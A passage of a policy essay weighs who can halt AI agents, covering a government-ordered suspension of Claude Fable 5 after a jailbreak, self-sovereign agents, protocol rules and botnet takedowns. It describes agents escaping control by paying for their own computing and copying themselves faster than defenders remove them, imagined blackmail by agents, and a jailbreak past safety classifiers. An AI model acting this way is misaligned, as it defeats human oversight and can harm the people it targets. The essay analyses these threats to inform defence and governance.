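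The July episode supports that modest advice better than it supports the case against central stops. A filter refused certain requests, but nobody shut a model down or closed Hugging Face's account. AI-assisted monitoring had already raised the alarm, so the refusals hindered the investigation rather than the detection. Model companies could reduce the problem by approving trusted defenders in advance. That would suit a firm as well known as Hugging Face, but a small hospital might not have applied before it was attacked.

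Lieu, like Delangue, starts from the fact that closed models did the hacking. According to his office's *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), he told CNBC that this is why Congress should act before the end of the year. The two men's proposals are compatible. Congress could require both public disclosure and a way to switch a company's model off, and defenders could keep open models for their own use. The main conflict is over those open models, because criminals can download them as easily as hospitals can.

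The problem is worse for smaller countries, which cannot vote out the government that controls the hub. Farrell and Newman find that only the United States and a few others, notably the European Union and increasingly China, can weaponize networks. A country whose ministries rent agents from an American company has no standing in the Act's appeal process. The safety side's usual assurances about courts and Congress are weakest for such a country, because both institutions are American.

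Countries that fear exclusion look for substitutes. Farrell and Newman describe how China reconsidered its dependence on foreign chips after the United States moved to cut off the Chinese firm ZTE, and how Russia explored a payment system based on blockchain, a shared ledger that needs no central authority. Open-weight models and peer-to-peer agent networks could also be such substitutes. This should worry people who want to keep control points for safety, because each use that other countries see as abusive gives them a reason to leave, and once they have left, the control point can't stop their harmful agents.

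### Where the two sides disagree about the facts

Some of the quarrel is about values, such as how much freedom a person would give up to avoid a rare disaster. But much of it turns on four questions that evidence could help to answer:

- **How well do central halts work?** If harmful agents quickly move to another company's model or a downloaded one, central control gives companies and governments power over lawful users and buys little safety. If most operators give up or lose a lot of time, the case for keeping it improves.
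- **Can anyone stop a decentralized network anyway?** Police might still reach its members through their servers, internet providers or money. The easier this is, the less safety a society loses by doing without central control points.
- **How often do holders misuse the power?** Thierer expects misuse to be the more likely outcome, while the Act's sponsors trust its limits to prevent it. A fair count would include the times when someone used such a power properly, which attract less attention.
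- **Can several parties share the power?** A rule that independent parties must agree before a stop takes effect would make abuse harder. It would help the safety side only if they could agree within hours, since in July the agents went from sharing stolen credentials to administrator access in about two days.

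## The case that no shutdown will be reliable

Most people who argue about who should have the power to stop AI agents assume that somebody will have it, but others expect some agents to be unstoppable, whatever the platforms do, and want governments to prepare for that. Dean Ball bases his argument for this view on where he thinks AI is heading in *On the Loose* (2026), an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. *Is Decentralized AI Governable?* (Hu and Rong, 2026) starts from how law works and concludes that some rules will have to be built into the software that agents run on.

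### Agents that pay their own way

Ball is worried about self-sovereign agents, which earn money, pay for their own computing and keep themselves running without a human operator. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how an ordinary agent could become one in stages. At first a person supplies its accounts and computing, and can stop it by ending the program or revoking its credentials. Next it covers its own costs but still depends on one machine or account, so shutting that down can disable it however much money it has. Then it can start copies of itself on other machines. Finally, it also changes its tactics and code when platforms change their defences.

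Such an agent must meet two conditions to last. First, its expected revenue must cover its costs, which include model calls, tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. Qu and colleagues cite an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, and a model that its maker says can run for about $1 an hour. At that price, running the model around the clock would cost $168 a week, leaving $32 for everything else. But the two figures come from different systems, and the $200 figure comes from a LinkedIn post by the agent's builder, so they are weak evidence that an agent could break even.

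The second condition is that the agent starts working copies faster than defenders remove them, which the paper writes as λ_spawn > λ_takedown. If a group of agents starts ten copies a day, it shrinks and eventually disappears when defenders remove twelve a day, but grows when they remove only eight.

Qu and colleagues say that no fully self-sovereign agent exists yet. They cite a 2025 benchmark of freelance projects on which a leading agent succeeded only 2.5% of the time. Agents have improved since then, and an agent needs only one narrow kind of paid work to support itself. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were not self-sovereign, as ITWeb's *Self-sovereign AI agents* explains, because they earned nothing and other people paid for every machine they used.

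### Why Ball thinks they are inevitable

Ball is a former White House adviser and, according to Persuasion's *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI*, was the main staff drafter of America's AI Action Plan. His argument, which does not require AI to be conscious, is that companies want agents that can work alone for long periods, and many of the abilities this takes would also help an agent survive by itself. An agent with a long-term goal also has a reason to hold on to its money, computing power and copies, because losing them would make the goal harder to reach. One company might train its agents not to behave like this, but nobody can impose that training on every AI company.

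The first self-sovereign agents could escape while a company is training or testing them, or break out of a system already in use. Somebody could also release them on purpose. Ball says he has met people, some of them well funded, who intend to do this, either as a kind of performance art or because they believe software can never be unsafe. He expects the agents to work in groups that might spread across dozens of cloud companies, in which case no one company could shut down a whole group.

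Ball only briefly discusses banning open-weight models. He thinks self-sovereign agents will arrive under any rules, so he concludes that a ban would not solve the problem and that people may need more open-weight models to defend themselves. He is right that a closed model could also escape from its maker. But even if a ban didn't prevent self-sovereign agents, it might delay the first one or reduce how many followed.

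Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, has a similar fear but recommends nearly the opposite. In a 2026 report, he warns that the United States must prepare for prevention to fail, according to Digi24's *Agenții AI care scapă de sub control ar putea să nu fie*. He also calls for international limits on open-weight releases and legal liability for people who build or deploy these agents, according to Novosti's *Najveći rizik AI su agenti koji teže sopstvenom opstanku bez nadzora*. These measures could reduce the number of agents that get through, even if they don't stop them all.

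### Computing costs and an identity system

Ball sees only one natural limit on these agents, the cost of computing. Most software costs almost nothing to copy and run, but a large AI model needs a lot of computing power, so agents can multiply only as fast as they can pay for it. He expects them to compete for online odd jobs until the pay barely covers their costs. Crime may pay better, and he imagines agents searching data for embarrassing secrets to use for blackmail. He doesn't know how many self-sovereign agents there will be, but there may be comparatively few if they struggle to make a profit.

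Ball opposes a complete ban because it would shut law-abiding agents out of honest work and push them towards crime, much as he thinks the War on Drugs made the drug trade worse. He would instead give every agent a permanent identifier, similar to a Social Security number. If an agent worked for a person, the identifier would show anyone dealing with it that it had a responsible owner. If a self-sovereign agent committed crimes, a blacklist would cut it off from legitimate business and the authorities could freeze its assets.

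Even law-abiding self-sovereign agents would face restrictions on buying property or operating machinery. People could still post anonymously on social media but could not rent large amounts of computing power anonymously.

Ball leaves open whether an identifier should belong to one running copy or to a whole family of models. If it belongs to one copy, a blacklisted agent could start another and try to register it as new. If it belongs to the family, a few criminals could get every law-abiding agent built on the same model blacklisted. Freezing assets would also be difficult. Qu and colleagues point out that nobody can disable a cryptocurrency wallet at the protocol level, so a freeze would mostly depend on exchanges and businesses refusing the money.

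Ball's forecast also gives reason to doubt his remedy. If honest work pays as badly as he predicts, permission to do it may not draw many agents away from crime. He admits that nobody is close to building the identity system, and he doubts that the US government could lead the effort successfully.

### Whether possible means inevitable

Ball's forecast requires somebody to release a self-sovereign agent and the agent to survive. It is plausible that somebody will try. Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026) describes an Army programme seeking agents that copy themselves onto nearby devices and attack with minimal human oversight. These agents would be meant to destroy themselves afterwards rather than earn money to keep running, and it is unclear whether a working version exists. Still, the programme shows that a powerful government wants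 agents that would be hard to stop once released.

Survival is much less certain, because it depends on how quickly defenders act. The customer identity checks that Barnett and colleagues suggest would slow the copying, and cloud companies could remove copies faster by watching for programs that rent servers in unusual ways. Qu and colleagues recommend this kind of monitoring. Ball's argument doesn't show that the agents would outpace defenders who were trying hard.

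Whether an agent can be stopped also depends on choices its builders make. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) describes an agent built on a public blockchain that still depends on humans for funding and control of its keys. The paper calls each of these dependencies "load-bearing for safety" and calls for a way to pause the agent by vote before anyone lets it both fund and copy itself. Careful builders can't prevent reckless ones from leaving this out, and an agent could still escape by accident. But if most builders kept such a pause, there would be fewer agents that nobody could stop.

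Ball is probably right that somebody will eventually release a self-sovereign agent, but a government needs to know how soon these agents will come, how many there will be and how long they will last. One reader of the essay called it outrageous that people at AI companies describe the danger as inevitable. Ball has a stake in the matter, since The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI* identifies him as OpenAI's head of strategic futures in October 2026. The article, which is critical of him, reports that he left more room for choice in a lecture that month than he does in his essay, saying that people could keep control mainly by no longer creating the systems that threaten it.

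### Whether stopping the rest is still worthwhile

Qu and colleagues argue that central control "affects prevalence, not existence", in reply to people who expect it to prevent self-sovereign agents. They mean this as a limit on control, but reducing prevalence is also a reason to keep it. The harm from invoice fraud depends mostly on how many agents commit it, so platforms that stop nine fraudulent agents out of ten protect the businesses those nine would have cheated. But if an agent can disable a power grid, one survivor might be enough for a disaster. Qu and colleagues also warn against dismissing self-sovereign agents because they are rare, since early malware and botnets seemed marginal at first too.

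Stopping an agent early can also keep it from becoming unstoppable. In the first two stages, somebody can still revoke its credentials or shut down the machine it depends on. Once it can copy itself, shutting down one machine does little to stop it.

Developers who want to make money may also choose to keep some control. A developer could have all copies of an agent share one wallet, which would let the developer collect the earnings and restrain the copies by withdrawing the money. Qu and colleagues expect arrangements that pay the developer to appear before fully independent ones. They add that greater independence could protect an agent's income from account suspensions, and that some people will release agents as experiments, not for profit.

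Security specialists who doubt that a universal kill switch is possible still recommend local ones. Jason Rebholz, co-founder of the company Evoke Security, told IT Brew in *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* that a universal switch is "near impossible to implement today". He advises companies to control their own agents and defend their systems against other people's.

### When there is nobody to address

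Botao Amber Hu of the University of Oxford and Helena Rong of New York University Shanghai ask what happens to law when an agent has no operator to punish. A licence, a fine or a safety standard is a message to somebody who can comply with it, and Hu and Rong call this way of governing "normative address". It depends on four conditions:

- Authorities can identify somebody to address.
- They can tell whether that person is complying.
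- Some authority has jurisdiction over that person.
- The person can understand the rule and change what the system does.

Decentralized AI can break all four. Operators can be anonymous, and some hardware prevents even the machine's administrator from accessing a program. Activity can move to another country, as Bitcoin mining did after China banned it in 2021. An operator may also have given up the ability to change the agent. Hu and Rong divide AI systems into six layers, from the model's weights to its ownership, and argue that partial decentralization in several of them can produce a system that no single intervention can govern.

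They distinguish two ways that governing through an operator can fail. In an accountability gap, no identifiable person or body can be held responsible. In an incapacitation gap, the system keeps running even when authorities find the responsible person and compel them to cooperate. Either can occur alone. If an anonymous fraudster runs an agent on a rented server, the police may never learn who is responsible, but the hosting company can still switch the server off. Tornado Cash, a service for hiding the source of cryptocurrency payments, had an incapacitation gap, since it kept running after a court sentenced one of its founders to prison.

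Hu and Rong claim that the protocol is the only form of regulation that acts directly on decentralized AI. This claim is too strong if it means that law can do little, because the law can also act on suppliers and customers, as in the case of the rented server. Hu and Rong themselves cite research finding that sanctions sharply reduced the use of Tornado Cash, because other businesses complied. Their argument is strongest for an agent that has no identifiable supplier and doesn't need lawful businesses.

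### Building rules into the protocol

In an earlier paper, *Sovereign Agents* (2026), Hu and Rong argued that a decentralized agent is hard to override because of the infrastructure it runs on. They now propose building constraints into that infrastructure. A barrier down the middle of a road works even on drivers who would ignore a speed limit. Similarly, a protocol could require an agent to prove its identity before it can obtain computing power. An agent without proof would get none, so nobody would have to find and punish its owner.

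Their examples are two draft standards for Ethereum, a public blockchain. ERC-8004 sets up registries for agents' identities, reputations and other parties' checks of their work. Other agents can't use the registries to find an unregistered agent. ERC-8183 holds a customer's payment until an evaluator confirms the work, and an optional addition can block a job's funding if a reputation score is too low.

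These rules would do little to stop the invoice fraud described earlier. If the fraudster's agent hired a translator through ERC-8183, the evaluator might confirm that the translation was good without asking what the invoice was for. Complaints could eventually lower the agent's reputation, but the fraudster could register a new agent or hire translators elsewhere. Hu and Rong acknowledge that both standards are immature and govern only the agents that use them.

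### Who writes the protocol

Somebody has to write these rules, and Hu and Rong accept that this creates new control points. They name the makers of the sealed hardware, the communities that run blockchains, the maintainers of core software, and certification bodies. These groups often answer to the public less than regulators do, and the technical detail of their decisions can hide the political stakes. Hu and Rong therefore set four conditions for using this power legitimately:

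| Condition | What it requires | What makes it difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | People have properly authorised the rules | Voting by holders of a blockchain's tokens favours the rich, and few take part |
| Contestability | People can challenge, revise and override the rules | Blockchains resist changes, including good ones |
| Transparency | People can understand what the rules do and what trade-offs they make | Publishing the code does not explain it to most people |
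| Non-domination | Nobody can use the protocol to exercise arbitrary power over others | Power tends to concentrate again, even in decentralized systems |

Hu and Rong write that no existing proposal fully solves the problem. Letting people challenge and change the rules also conflicts with the aim of making them hard to evade. A small group that can change a protocol quickly can respond to a new kind of harmful agent, but anyone who gains influence over the group can change the protocol too. Requiring wide agreement makes abuse harder, but it may give a harmful agent days or weeks to exploit a known flaw. Hu and Rong suggest upgrade procedures and rules that expire unless renewed, but they don't say how fast an emergency change should be.

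They also expect some agents to move to blockchains with looser rules, but argue that this problem is easier to manage than anonymous operators because relatively few people build the infrastructure and authorities can identify them. That is plausible, though a single permissive blockchain could give harmful agents somewhere to go. Relying on a small number of identifiable parties also creates control points that governments could abuse, much as critics fear they would abuse those at AI companies.

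## The Claude Fable 5 suspension of June 2026

The US government has already halted AI models through the company that runs them. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and that evening Anthropic disabled both models for every customer. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout* (2026), this was the first time a government intervention had led to the suspension of general access to a model. The case is good evidence of how a central halt works but weaker evidence of whether one stops harmful agents, because nobody has publicly shown that an agent was misusing either model.

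### From a jailbreak to an order

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic considers the model better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. The company therefore gave Mythos 5, the less restricted version, only to selected partners for defensive security work. It released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June with stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests for help with hacking.

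Within days, researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a jailbreak (a way of wording requests that gets past such safeguards). *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. They referred him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent about the jailbreak, but also said that other companies' models worried him. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

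The two sides disagree about what happened next. Nolan (2026), in *A warning from Amazon*, reports the account of David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump. Sacks says the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and reluctantly issued the order when Amodei refused. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 pm Eastern time, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and offered no details of the threat.

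The formal order, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 pm. It required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model to any destination worldwide or to any "foreign person". Lutnick also threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. His stated concern was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports. He did not explain what they might do with them. The department did not publish the letter, so the public learned its wording only after journalists obtained copies several days later.

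### How fast the models went off

The most precise record of the cut-off comes from the software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. His script sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute and got its last reply just before 9:58 pm. The next attempt failed at 9:59 pm, four hours and 38 minutes after the order arrived.

That is one user's reading, but Axios also puts the cut-off at about 10 pm. It is unclear how much of the delay was technical. Amodei and his colleagues kept arguing with officials after learning of the order, so Anthropic could perhaps have acted faster if it had seen the situation as an emergency. Even a halt this slow would have been fast enough to limit the attack on Hugging Face, if OpenAI had noticed the attack in time. In June, Amazon's researchers had already found the problem, which was a weakness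 in a model's safeguards rather than an agent doing harm.

Anthropic already had the technical means to suspend Claude Fable 5. Its customers never receive the model's weights, as Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, so none of them had a copy they could keep running.

### Why a rule about nationality stopped everyone

Export law usually governs what leaves the country, but it also has a "deemed export" rule. Under this rule, a company that shares controlled technology with a foreigner who is in America has legally exported it to wherever that foreigner is from. Lutnick's order therefore covered a French programmer in California as well as one in Paris. It also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff, some of whom the company might have needed to fix the problem.

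Anthropic says it had to block everyone because the order took effect immediately and it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. This is plausible, since a company might know where a customer is without knowing their nationality, and an American business may employ people from many countries. Agents make the check harder. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), warns businesses that compliance may extend to internal tools and autonomous agents that call a restricted model. Anthropic would see a request from an agent's harness, while the foreign employee whose work prompted it might be several steps removed from that request.

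The government probably chose such an awkward law because, as Christakis (2026) argues in *The Anthropic episode*, export control was the only tool it could use at once. A law on economic emergencies would have required the president to declare a national emergency over a threat that came at least substantially from abroad. The Defense Production Act is better suited to making companies produce things than to making them withdraw a product, and no agency can recall AI software as the Food and Drug Administration can recall a medicine. Christakis also notes that officials had reportedly first asked for a voluntary withdrawal that would have applied to Americans too. If so, the worldwide shutdown was closer to what they wanted than their order was.

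The order was narrow in naming only two models and leaving Anthropic's others running, but it singled out the wrong users. It covered a British engineer protecting a hospital's computers but not an American criminal. Semafor reported that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had used the jailbreak, but it could not say what the suspicion was based on, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised the matter. If officials had known which accounts the group was using, Anthropic could have suspended only those.

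### An order of uncertain legality

The department relied on its power to control emerging technologies and its power to tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for particular exports. It had sent such letters before, for example to restrict sales of advanced chips to China. But according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), treating access to an AI model as an export was new. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department had advised companies that remote use of cloud software is not an export. A bill pending in Congress would extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its supporters thought the department lacked that power.

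Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers how the department might defend itself. The department could argue that access to a model hands over the technology itself, because a foreign company can ask the model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. But the department's rule on deemed exports excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though skilled engineers can sometimes work backwards from it to the source code. The possibility of copying doesn't make object code a deemed export, so it is hard to see why it should make a chat with Fable 5 one.

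Rozenshtein is more generous to the government. He calls the legal framework plausible because some of the model's answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might count as controlled technology. But he doubts that this would justify blocking every answer to every foreigner, unless Anthropic's filters were failing.

Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, and the department lifted the controls a week later. Anthropic had obeyed the order on the day it arrived, while publicly saying the order was wrong. Most companies would do the same to avoid a criminal penalty, so the uncertainty about the government's authority did not delay the halt.

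### What other models could do

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the jailbreak as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic later tested other models on the same material and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code showing how to exploit one of the vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested could do that too, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5.

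Anthropic had a stake in this finding, but the finding has some outside support. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any defender would ask. Christakis cites a New York Times report that some of the officials involved later considered the document behind the alarm misleading, because GPT-5.5 had the same capabilities.

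An administration official told Axios, however, that no other model on the market had reached Mythos's level. Both claims can be true. The researchers got ordinary results from Fable 5, but officials could still worry about what a better jailbreak would get out of it. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* argues that if people could easily get past Fable's safeguards, the risks might be large enough to justify intervention. Anthropic replies that thousands of hours of testing had found no universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities, but admits that somebody will probably find one eventually.

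Whether the halt was complete depends on what a user wanted from the model. Anyone who wanted only what Amazon's report described could switch to another model within minutes, and the error message that ended Willison's test included an instruction to use Opus 4.8. The halt would hardly have hindered the invoice fraudster, since many models can write a fake invoice. An attacker who needed the strongest hacking model available would have lost access to it, but only until another company or a maker of open-weight models matched it.

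Cybersecurity defenders also lost access. In *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*, PYMNTS counted more than 120 security and technology professionals who signed an open letter, dated 14 June, asking the government to lift the controls.

### How access came back

It took hours to switch the models off and almost three weeks to bring Fable 5 back. Anthropic's technical staff met officials nearly every day. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to return for a list of approved organizations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that he kept Fable 5 restricted and reserved the right to change the list "at any time". The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day.

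By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8 instead. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding, and some users complained that Fable 5 had become worse.

Sacks could call this a success because Anthropic fixed a fault it had at first dismissed as minor. But if Anthropic is right that weaker models could do the same things, the fix did little to make the world safer and made ordinary programming more annoying. The government has not published the evidence that would show which view is right.

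### What each side can take from it

Supporters of central control points can point out that the government got a model withdrawn about a day after hearing of a possible danger. Some critics of the order still want governments to have that ability. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told MeriTalk that the decision failed the test of a clear, rules-based process, but that the government must be able to block advanced models in extraordinary situations (*Trump Administration Orders Anthropic to Suspend Top AI Models*).

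Anthropic similarly supports a power to block unsafe deployments under a law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", but says this order met none of those standards. Days before the order, Amodei had proposed letting the government block a model that outside assessors found unacceptably risky, with protection against political favouritism.

Opponents of control points can reply that one official, in an unpublished letter, took away a product that Anthropic says reached hundreds of millions of people. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said hospitals had been using Fable 5, and the former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity that somebody else can unplug. Christakis thinks Europeans were wrong to see the order as aimed at them, because Americans lost the models too, but he accepts that Europe's dependence is real.

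The secrecy also made the government's motives hard to judge. The government was already in court with Anthropic over the Pentagon's decision to label the company a supply-chain risk, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. Sacks denied any connection, but outsiders could not check whether he was telling the truth.

A person familiar with the events told Axios that the order amounted to a "de-facto licensing regime". On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI gave its new GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of trusted partners, before releasing them more widely in July. The delay may have given officials more time to look for dangers, but no law specified what they should look for or when they had to finish.

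The government could have acted just as quickly with less secrecy. Lutnick could have ordered the halt on Friday evening and published his reasons the following week, leaving out anything that would help an attacker. On 18 June four members of Congress sent him twelve questions in *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), which Rep. Liccardo's office published. They asked what evidence he had, whether other models had the same capability, whether Anthropic got a chance to fix the problem, and what it would take to lift the controls. One of the four, Ted Lieu, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act five weeks later.

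## Whether a network without a central server can be stopped: botnets

Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 for everyone because its customers had no copies of their own. Nobody has much experience halting a peer-to-peer network of AI agents, but police and security companies have spent many years trying to halt botnets, some of which also have no central server.

A botnet is a network of other people's computers and devices, called bots, that an operator has secretly infected with malicious software (malware) and controls remotely. Operators use bots to steal money and passwords, send spam, or carry out distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, in which many devices flood a website with traffic until it fails.

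### Central and peer-to-peer botnets

In a centralized botnet, every bot contacts a command-and-control server to get commands. The malware usually contains the server's domain name, so defenders can seize the server or get the company that registered the domain to hand over the domain. They can then redirect the bots' connections to their own computers, which is called sinkholing. The bots stop receiving commands, and the defenders can see which machines are infected.

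The U.S. Department of Justice's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* describes a peer-to-peer botnet as a network of bots that communicate directly with each other to share commands. Each bot keeps a list of other bots' addresses, and the operator's orders pass from one bot to the next. Ordinary sinkholing doesn't work against this kind of botnet because there is no single server to redirect the bots away from.

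Some botnets combine the two designs. KadNap, which the network company Lumen discovered in August 2025, has infected more than 14,000 devices, mostly Asus home routers. It hides its control servers inside a peer-to-peer network, where its traffic looks like that of lawful file-sharing programs. According to LeMagIT's *Botnets* (2026), this makes the botnet extremely difficult to neutralise. The peer-to-peer layer makes the control servers harder to find but does not eliminate them, and Lumen could still block traffic to the ones it had identified.

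### How many machines defenders must remove

Suppose that machines drop out of a botnet at random, perhaps because their owners happen to clean or replace them. At first the others can still pass messages along. Network theory gives the fraction *f* that must go before a large random network breaks up into small fragments:

*f* = 1 − 1/(κ − 1)

Here κ is the mean of the squared number of links per machine, divided by the mean number of links. It equals the average number of links at a machine that a message reaches by following a link. This is higher than the average across all machines because more links lead to well-connected machines.

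The message arrives along one link, so it can leave along κ − 1 others. After a fraction *f* of the machines is gone, only (1 − *f*)(κ − 1) of those links lead to a working machine. The message can keep spreading if that number is above one, but soon dies out if it is below one. Setting the number equal to one gives the formula.

In a Poisson random network, any two machines are equally likely to be linked. The mean of the squared link counts then equals the square of the mean link count plus the mean itself, so κ is one more than the mean number of links. The formula becomes *f* = 1 − 1/(mean links). If machines have ten links each on average, 90% of them must be removed, or 13,500 in a botnet of 15,000.

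A botnet with a central server is roughly a star network, in which every machine links only to the one at the centre. Removing the central machine disconnects all the others. Random removals would probably miss it for a long time, but defenders who know where it is need to remove only that machine.

Defenders can also target the best-connected machines in a peer-to-peer network. How much this helps depends on how unevenly the links are spread:

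| Network | Random removal needed | Removal needed if the best-connected go first |
|---|---|---|
| Poisson, 10 links each on average | 90% | About 72% |
| 90% of machines have 3 links, 10% have 73 | 98% | About 10% |
| Star | Any number, until the centre happens to go | One machine |

The network in the second row also averages ten links per machine. It is the hardest to break up by removing machines at random, because some hubs keep working until nearly all the machines are gone. But removing the hubs breaks it up, because 73% of all link ends belong to them. A message that reaches an ordinary machine can then leave by two other links, each with only a 27% chance of leading to another ordinary machine. That makes 0.54 onward links on average, which is too few for the message to keep spreading.

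A third method leaves the machines running and cuts the links between them. If defenders can get false addresses into the bots' lists, each false address replaces a real link. The threshold is the same, so in the Poisson example defenders must replace 90% of the links. But they can do this by sending messages from their own computers, whereas to remove machines they would have to find the owners of all 13,500.

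The formula assumes that a botnet doesn't replace what it loses, but real bots look for new peers when they lose old ones, and some malware keeps infecting new machines. Defenders who remove bots slowly may therefore never reach the threshold. For the same reason, a group of self-sovereign agents survives if it makes copies faster than defenders delete them.

Rossow, Andriesse and colleagues (2013), in *P2PWNED*, modelled real peer-to-peer botnets and tested ways of disrupting them. They estimated that some contained more than a million bots. They found exploitable weaknesses in Kelihos and ZeroAccess, but judged Zeus and Sality highly resilient to sinkholing. Defenders later sinkholed both, Zeus in 2014 and Sality in 2026. The 2013 judgement was still a fair guide to the difficulty, since Sality lasted another 13 years.

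### The March 2026 action against four central botnets

On 19 March 2026 the United States, Canada and Germany acted against four botnets called Aisuru, KimWolf, JackSkid and Mossad. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026) says the botnets had infected more than three million devices in total, mostly things like web cameras, video recorders and home routers. Their operators rented the devices out to other criminals. Some of the attacks reached about 30 terabits per second, a record.

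American investigators had warrants to seize U.S.-registered domains, virtual servers and other infrastructure. According to Pulsedive's *The Operations of the Swarm*, an affidavit shows that some of KimWolf's command servers were rented from the cloud company DigitalOcean. Canadian and German police meanwhile targeted the people who ran the botnets. The Justice Department thanked 20 companies and other private organizations, including Amazon, Google and PayPal, for their help.

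Companies had already been trying to stop these botnets for months. Clubic's *Comment ces chercheurs tentent d'enrayer les botnets Kimwolf et Aisuru* (2026) reports that Lumen blocked traffic to more than 550 of Aisuru's and KimWolf's command servers in four months. Each time, the operators had new servers running within hours. In March, Lumen told The Hacker News (2026) that it had now blocked nearly 1,000. A botnet that depends on central servers is easy to interrupt, but its operator can rent new ones. Police could do more than Lumen because they could seize several kinds of infrastructure at once and pursue the operators.

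### Whether the four botnets returned

The clearest figures on what happened next come from Cloudflare, a company that protects websites against DDoS attacks. In the first half of 2026, Cloudflare (2026) blocked 935 attacks larger than one terabit per second, 130 of them between January and March and 805 between April and June. The number of these attacks therefore rose about sixfold just after the police action. It fell to 251 between July and September, which Cloudflare calls "possibly a reflection" of the action against the four botnets.

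The timing makes it doubtful that the seizures caused the fall, which came more than three months later, after a steep rise. Even the lower figure was nearly double that of the first quarter, when the botnets were running until almost the end of the quarter. The rise may have had a different cause, however. Cloudflare found that attackers were moving from direct botnet floods to reflection, in which they trick other people's servers into sending large replies to the victim. Without the seizures, the spring might have been worse.

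CNews' *Ликвидация ботнетов Aisuru и Kimwolf не позволила улучшить ситуацию с DDoS-атаками* (2026) reports a gloomier assessment from StormWall, a Russian company that also sells DDoS protection. Two months after the takedown of Aisuru and Kimwolf, the United States and Brazil were still the two largest sources of attack traffic, and little had changed in Russia. StormWall profits when customers are worried, but so does Cloudflare, whose assessment was somewhat more positive.

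Neither company's figures show whether the same four botnets were still running. There is other evidence about KimWolf, though people have read too much into it. In August, Unit 42 (2026), the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a seventh version of the malware that looks up its command server in a directory on the Ethereum blockchain. If the lookup fails, the malware tries an address on Tor, a network that hides where servers are. CyberScoop's *Kimwolf botnet rebuilt to survive takedowns, researchers say* points out that no company controls the directory entry, so there is nobody to serve with a removal order.

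Unit 42 found the new version on 3 February, six weeks before the March seizure. Its developers were responding to takedowns in December, not to the seizure. The command servers that Unit 42 traced date from before 4 February, so they don't show whether it survived the seizure. According to CyberScoop, nobody knows whether the earlier operators made the new version or someone else borrowed the name. In May, Canadian police arrested a man whom US prosecutors accuse of running KimWolf.

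The new design does not make the botnet immune either. A directory entry that nobody can delete still has to point to a server. Unit 42 traced 22 servers with the same security key to a single network in Saint Petersburg. For American police, the need for Russian cooperation is a bigger obstacle there than the blockchain. Defenders have also disrupted Glassworm, a botnet that used similar methods. According to CrowdStrike's *Disrupting Glassworm*, it had four command channels, including one on a blockchain and one in the peer-to-peer network of the file-sharing system BitTorrent.

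The rise of new botnets is better documented than the return of the old ones. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported in March that several had copied KimWolf's way of getting behind home routers and were competing for the same devices. Cloudflare names two newer botnets, Dysphoria and Evooo1Bot. Clubic's *Boîtiers Android TV* (2026) puts Dysphoria at 200,000 devices and reports that it too finds its servers through a blockchain. The seizures left millions of badly protected devices in people's homes, and anyone who knew how could infect them again.

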